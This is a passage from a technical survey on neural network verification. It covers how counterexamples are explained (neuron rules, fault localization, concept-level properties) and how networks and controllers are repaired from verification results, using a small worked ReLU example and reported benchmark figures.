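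These explanations are also easier to read than lists of pixels, because table columns have names. But the approach doesn't help with an existing image classifier, and a model that adds up separate contributions from small groups of pixels would struggle to recognise shapes.

### Rules about neurons

Explanations can also refer to the network's internal state. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues proposed rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property". To find candidate rules, they run the network on many inputs, record which neurons are on for each, and train a decision tree on the results. A verifier then tries to prove each rule for all inputs.

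In the example network, property B holds whenever h1 and h2 are both off. But no combination of on and off implies that B fails, because all four triangles meet at (0, 0), where y is 0 and B holds. The witness (1, 0) and the safe point (0.5, 0) also have the same activation pattern.

A suitable rule exists only if the network has a neuron that switches in the right place. Suppose it has a third neuron, ReLU(x1 − 0.75), whose output has a weight of zero and so never affects y. The rule "if the third neuron is on, B fails" is true for every input and covers 8/9 of the failure region, even though the third neuron plays no part in causing the failure.

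Neuron fault localization has the same weakness. It borrows a technique from software testing, where engineers look for lines of code that run mostly in failed tests. A common score for a neuron is:

(failing inputs with the neuron on) / √(all failing inputs × all inputs with the neuron on)

For property B, with inputs spread evenly over the square, the scores are:

| Neuron | On in failing inputs | On in safe inputs | Score |
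|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 |
| h2 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 |
| third neuron | 89% | 0% | 0.94 |

The method attributes most of the failure to the one neuron that has no effect. Switching that neuron off is a simple test that would expose the mistake, because y does not change.

In 2019, Eniser and colleagues computed such scores for image classifiers with a tool called DeepFault. They then changed images to make the highest-scoring neurons more active, and the classifiers misclassified many of the changed images. This is evidence that the neurons can influence the output, but not that they caused the original mistakes.

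Switching neurons off works less well when many neurons share a task. Suppose ten identical copies of h1 each contribute a tenth of its output. At (1, 0), switching off any one copy lowers y only from 2 to 1.9, so B still fails and no copy seems to matter. Switching off any five lowers y to 1.5 and removes the violation. The copies therefore contribute equally to the failure, and no single copy explains it.

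Trained networks make this harder, because a feature such as "has wheels" can be spread over many neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated features. Knowing the network's mechanism, as in the compact proofs about small transformers, would explain more than a ranking of neurons, but people have to work out that mechanism first.

### Failures in human terms

A developer would rather read "the network took the dog's ears for horns" than a list of pixels or neurons. In 2024, Mangal and colleagues proposed a way to write and check properties in terms of concepts like ears and horns, using a vision-language model. Such a model is trained on images and their captions, and turns pictures and phrases into vectors. The closer a picture's vector is to the vector for "wheels", the more strongly the concept counts as present.

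A property might require that whenever a classifier answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". To check it, Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map from the classifier's internal vectors to those of a vision-language model. The map expresses each concept as a simple function of the classifier's internal values, so a verifier can analyze the last layers without starting from pixels.

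The proof covers these last layers, for all internal vectors in a chosen region. It relies on three assumptions that nobody has proved:

- The linear map translates correctly between the two models.
- The vision-language model's idea of "wheels" matches what people mean by the word.
- The chosen region contains the internal vectors that matter in practice.

The translation can go wrong even in the example network. The formula (h1 + h2)/2 is one way to read the concept "x1" from the hidden neurons, and on the right triangle it equals x1 exactly. Since y = h1 + h2, a verifier can prove that B fails precisely when the concept, as computed by this formula, is above 0.75. But at (0.6, 0.95) the formula gives 0.775 while x1 is only 0.6, so the proof is correct for the formula but does not establish the same result for x1.

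A counterexample to a concept-level property can also be an internal vector that no image produces, so these properties are more useful for finding possible faults in a classifier than for guaranteeing that it is correct. A developer can check a possible fault by looking for real images that show it.

### What works for programs and circuits

Model checking, which verifies programs and circuits by exploring their possible states, has had ways of explaining counterexamples since at least 2003, when Ball, Naik and Rajamani published one. Their method compares a failing run of a program with correct runs and reports the steps that occur only in the failing one. It then blocks those steps and searches again, so it can find several errors with different causes.

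In 2009, Beer and colleagues took a different approach, using a formal definition of cause. Roughly, the value of a variable at some moment is a cause of the failure if changing it would make the failure disappear, possibly after other changes that don't remove the failure on their own. Their tool marks these values with red dots on the run to show engineers where to look. Finding all the causes exactly can take too long, so the tool uses a faster approximation.

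Both methods rely on conditions that neural networks don't meet. Comparing runs works because a program takes different steps on different inputs. A network performs the same operations on every input, and only the numbers change. The nearest equivalent to a step is a neuron switching on, but (1, 0) and the safe point (0.5, 0) switch on the same neurons.

The definition of cause applies to networks and gives a sensible result for inputs. At (1, 0), x1 is a cause and x2 is not, which agrees with the sufficient reason. The definition is less useful for neurons. With ten copies of h1, every copy is a cause, because switching it off removes the violation if four others are already off. In a trained network, thousands of neurons could qualify in the same way, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from seeing them all marked.

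Changing one neuron at a time can also create impossible states. If h1 is set to 2 while h2 stays at 1, y is 3, which no input on the square can produce. How the network behaves in such a state may be unrelated to how it fails on real inputs.

Explanations of programs also benefit from names that people have chosen. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small neural network to turn model-checking results about financial compliance into plain English. A second network reconstructs the result from the English, and a program checks whether the reconstruction adds anything that wasn't in the original. On 420 test cases, 90 percent of the explanations passed, compared with 76 percent for the best combination of large language models.

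The system copies the names of states from the verification result, which prevents it from inventing them. It has 207 named states to choose from. A counterexample from an image classifier contains only pixel values, so a similar system would first need a reliable way to name what those pixels show.

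## Repairing a network from verification results

Repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a property it violated, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. It offers a practical way to test whether a map of the failure region is more useful than a single counterexample, since more useful diagnostic information should lead to better repairs.

### The counterexample-guided loop

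The most common method needs only one counterexample at a time:

1. Ask a verifier whether the property holds, and stop if it does.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to a list.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network satisfies the property at every input on the list, with as little damage as possible.
4. Go back to step 1.

Damage can mean a higher training loss or a larger change to the weights. *SpecRepair* (2021) carries out step 3 by retraining the network with a penalty for each listed input that still violates the property.

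To repair property B, the claim that y is at most 1.5, suppose the loop may change the two output weights, so that y = v1·h1 + v2·h2. Both weights start at 1, and the loop keeps the sum of the changes as small as possible. It could proceed like this:

| Round | Counterexample | New constraint | New v1, v2 | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | v1 + v2 ≤ 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2·v1 ≤ 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 2 |
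| 3 | (1, −1) | 2·v2 ≤ 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 |

Round 1 fixes (1, 0) but leaves a violation at (1, 1), and round 2 moves the violation to the opposite corner. B holds on the whole square only after round 3. If the loop had kept the largest single weight change small instead of the sum of the changes, it would have chosen 0.75 for both weights after the first counterexample. How a method uses a counterexample can therefore matter as much as how many counterexamples it has.

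The repair also lowers y by a quarter wherever y was positive, including on the 61 percent of the square where y was positive and B already held. Replacing the output with 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − y) would change it only where B is violated, and requires no counterexample. This works because B sets the same limit on the output everywhere, though 1.5 may still be the wrong output for the violating inputs. Local robustness has no such shortcut, because the correct label differs from image to image.

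### Whether the loop ends

Each round could create a new violation, so the loop might run forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when it is certain to end:

| Model and input set | Counterexample | Always ends? |
|---|---|---|
| linear model, polytope | worst violation | yes |
| single ReLU neuron, box | worst violation | yes |
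| neural network, bounded set | worst violation | unknown |
| neural network, unbounded set | worst violation | no |
| even a linear model on a bounded set | any violation | no |

The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function reaches its worst value at a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, and once a corner is on the list it can't be a counterexample again. The same argument applies to the repair of B, because changing only the output weights leaves the four triangles in place. If the loop also changes the hidden weights, the triangles and their corners move, so the argument fails.

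The last row has a simple example. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, and the output must never be negative for x between 0 and 1. The right repair is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching ½. The loop raises θ just enough to fix each violation, so θ never reaches ½. If the verifier returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would reach θ = 1 in one round.

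Most verifiers return the first violation they find, but in experiments by Boetius and colleagues this did not lead to an exceedingly high number of rounds. Some repairs still failed because they ran out of time or because step 3 could not remove a counterexample. Searching for the worst violation usually took fewer rounds on the larger networks, but each search took longer, so accepting the first violation was faster overall in most cases. With a limit of three hours per network, accepting the first violation repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option, while searching for the worst violation repaired about 82 percent of them.

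Repair did little damage to the networks' other behaviour. On a grid of over 24 million inputs that had not violated the property, the repaired ACAS Xu networks typically gave the same advisory as the originals 99.6 percent of the time. But the original violations had been acceptable behaviour, and repair enforces a property whether or not it is the right one. A digit classifier kept its accuracy of about 97 percent, although each repair made it robust around only 25 training images.

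An attack can replace the verifier in the early rounds. Using a gradient attack first was the fastest option in 70 percent of the digit repairs. The last round still requires a proof, so the loop can't certify a network that is too large to verify.

### Repairing points and polytopes

Changing a hidden weight changes both the neuron's value and the boundary where it switches on. In the example network, changing the weight on x2 in h1 moves the diagonal along which h1 switches on. Moving this boundary makes exact repair hard, because an input can change from one activation pattern to another.

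PRDNN, the method in Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), uses two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other computes the output with the same neurons on, and the repair changes one of its layers. Because the repair doesn't affect which neurons are on, the output at any given input is a linear function of the weight changes. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change that gives the required output at every listed point, or prove that no change to that layer does. One drawback is that the repaired network's output can jump where a hidden neuron switches on or off.

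PRDNN can also repair whole polytopes. Because the repair doesn't move the linear regions, constraining the output at their corners is enough. For property B, the four triangles have five distinct corners, and y can be positive at only two of them, where it equals 2·v1 and 2·v2. Solving the linear program once sets both weights to 0.75, which proves B for the entire square. This method needs a complete list of the linear regions instead of a counterexample. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute that list only for input sets with one or two dimensions.

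These are their results:

| Network | Parameters | What they repaired | Time | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | 752 images | 8.5 minutes | accuracy falls by 5.3 points |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines of images | 18 seconds to 11 minutes | accuracy falls by 5.9 to 2.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of the input set | 21 seconds | none at 5,466 sampled inputs |

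The original SqueezeNet correctly classified 18.6 percent of the 752 photographs, which researchers had collected because networks often misclassify them. PRDNN corrected all the errors, as did ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the listed images. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy elsewhere by at least 13 points and took over an hour. This comparison favours PRDNN because its result is for the layer whose repair did the least damage. Trying all ten layers one after another took more than four hours.

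The ACAS Xu guarantee covers only the ten slices, but the property concerns a five-dimensional set. The repair fixed all but 290 of 5,466 other counterexamples, so the property was still false. An earlier method that used a verifier to search for minimal weight changes had repaired only three points on the same network after running for days. In 2023, Tao and colleagues presented APRNN, which provably repairs networks without changing their architecture.

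### Patching one linear region at a time

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduced REASSURE, a tool that repairs a network without changing its original weights. For each faulty input, it adds a small patch network that corrects the output in the linear region around that input. According to *PRUNE* (2025), which sorts repair methods into retraining, changing selected weights and patching, this design makes repair more efficient.

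Patching a network requires more information than a single point but less than the full failure region. The activation pattern at (1, 0) identifies the right-hand triangle, and correcting y in that triangle removes 7/9 of the violations of B. The rest lie in the top and bottom triangles, so REASSURE would also need a counterexample from each.

The number of patches can become impractically large. For 20 copies of the example network, the claim that the total is at most 39.5 fails in about 3.5 billion linear regions, and each would need its own patch. Yet multiplying all 40 output weights by 0.9875 fixes them all. The counterexample-guided loop could find this repair from two inputs, one with every copy at (1, 1) and one with every copy at (1, −1), if it kept the largest weight change as small as possible. The final proof still takes billions of leaves if the verifier splits ReLUs and uses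 CROWN's bounds.

Patches can also make a network worse inside the regions they correct. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compares REASSURE with NNRepLayer, a method that repairs only individual samples. REASSURE guaranteed the property throughout each patched region but significantly reduced the network's performance there. NNRepLayer's developers ran this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation. They also measured "introduced bugs", the share of test inputs that were safe before the repair and faulty after it, which measures side effects more directly than overall accuracy does.

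### Training and repairing controllers

Developers of neural controllers often build verification into training. To prove that a controller is stable, they look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. They can train a network to act as this function and use the counterexample-guided loop to correct it.

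The loop can return more than one counterexample per round. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the linear regions of such a network and returns a counterexample from each one that fails. In its example, a network with eight neurons has 16 regions, ten of which fail. The tool lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, but this speedup doesn't show whether ten counterexamples lead to a better network than one.

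Developers can also use certified training, which needs no counterexamples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that, for a quadrotor, certified training can produce a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

If small violations remain after training, developers can weaken the claim instead of changing the network. The verifier in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) searches for counterexamples in the subproblems with the worst bounds, then shrinks the set of states covered by the stability claim until the set excludes those counterexamples. The equivalent for property B would be to restrict the claim to inputs with x1 at most 0.5.

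Repairing a finished controller is harder because the mistake may come long before the crash, as when a car is already too close and too fast to avoid a collision by braking. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one action in each. ReachECO computes which states the system can reach, and when some of them lead to an unsafe state, it searches for other actions. If none helps, it goes back one time step and tries again. A solver then looks for one controller that satisfies all the resulting constraints.

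ReachECO always terminates if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps and the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. It returns either a certified controller or "unknown". In one case it changed 39 cells of a car controller that had behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs. Those changes may have removed rare failures, or only false alarms caused by loose bounds.

Kresse and colleagues compared repair methods on a cruise control task, giving each one the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable:

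| Method | Controller | Certified? | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | cells | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on failing regions | cells | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning on failing regions | ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE patches | ReLU network | no | 88 s | 1.2% |

The first two methods started from the same kind of controller and used failing regions, but fine-tuning changed almost everything. REASSURE changed the least, partly because the ReLU network was safer to begin with. The verifier doesn't support patched networks, so nobody could certify REASSURE's result.

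A repair may have to cover a larger region than the violations do. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) presents a method for updating a controller's safety proof, called a certificate, when a new obstacle appears. In one case, local repair took 13.5 seconds, while retraining the whole certificate did not succeed within two hours. But when the repair region was reduced to 0.6 times its default size, repair failed on both benchmarks tested.

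### Whether regions beat points

The closest thing to a fair test is Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment with foggy digits. Each line in it runs from a clear image to a foggy version of the same image. PRDNN got the corners of the linear regions along each line, and fine-tuning got the same number of random points from the lines. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on other foggy images and on clear ones:

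| Lines | Method | Foggy images | Clear images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PRDNN, second layer | +30.7 | −1.3 | 115 s |
| 10 | fine-tuning, low learning rate | +27.5 | −8.3 | 0.6 s |
| 10 | fine-tuning, high learning rate | +4.2 | −56.0 | 0.4 s |
| 100 | PRDNN, second layer | +42.9 | −2.4 | 656 s |
| 100 | fine-tuning, low learning rate | +60.0 | −3.2 | 1.6 s |
| 100 | fine-tuning, high learning rate | +37.7 | −31.4 | 3.1 s |

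With ten lines, PRDNN did better on both foggy and clear images. With 100 lines, fine-tuning at the low learning rate gained far more on foggy images, did slightly more damage on clear ones, and was about 400 times faster. Only PRDNN guaranteed the right label at every point on the lines. Random points tend to miss the corners where violations are worst. In the example network, the smallest change that satisfies B at (0.9, 0.95) lowers v1 only to 0.81, so y is still 1.62 at (1, 1).

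This experiment doesn't isolate the value of regions, because the methods differ in other ways. PRDNN changes one layer and keeps the change small, whereas fine-tuning changes every layer and doesn't limit the size of the change. The learning rate alone made a larger difference than the choice between regions and points. A version of fine-tuning that changed one layer did little damage, but it satisfied at most 71 percent of its points, partly because it was designed to stop early.

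ReachECO provides a cleaner comparison, since the repair method stays the same and only the information changes. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO kept no record of states from which it had proved a crash unavoidable. Keeping that record cut the average to 29 seconds, and supplying the exact set of these states in advance cut it to 3 seconds. The times varied widely between the five controllers and don't measure the quality of the repair. Still, this is good evidence that a verifier should keep what it proves during a failed run.

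With the same amount of compute, regions are clearly better when the developer needs a guarantee for a whole set, but there is no good evidence that they otherwise produce better repairs. Hyperlyve could test this directly by running the same training loop with either one counterexample per round or one from every failing region, and counting the time spent finding them.
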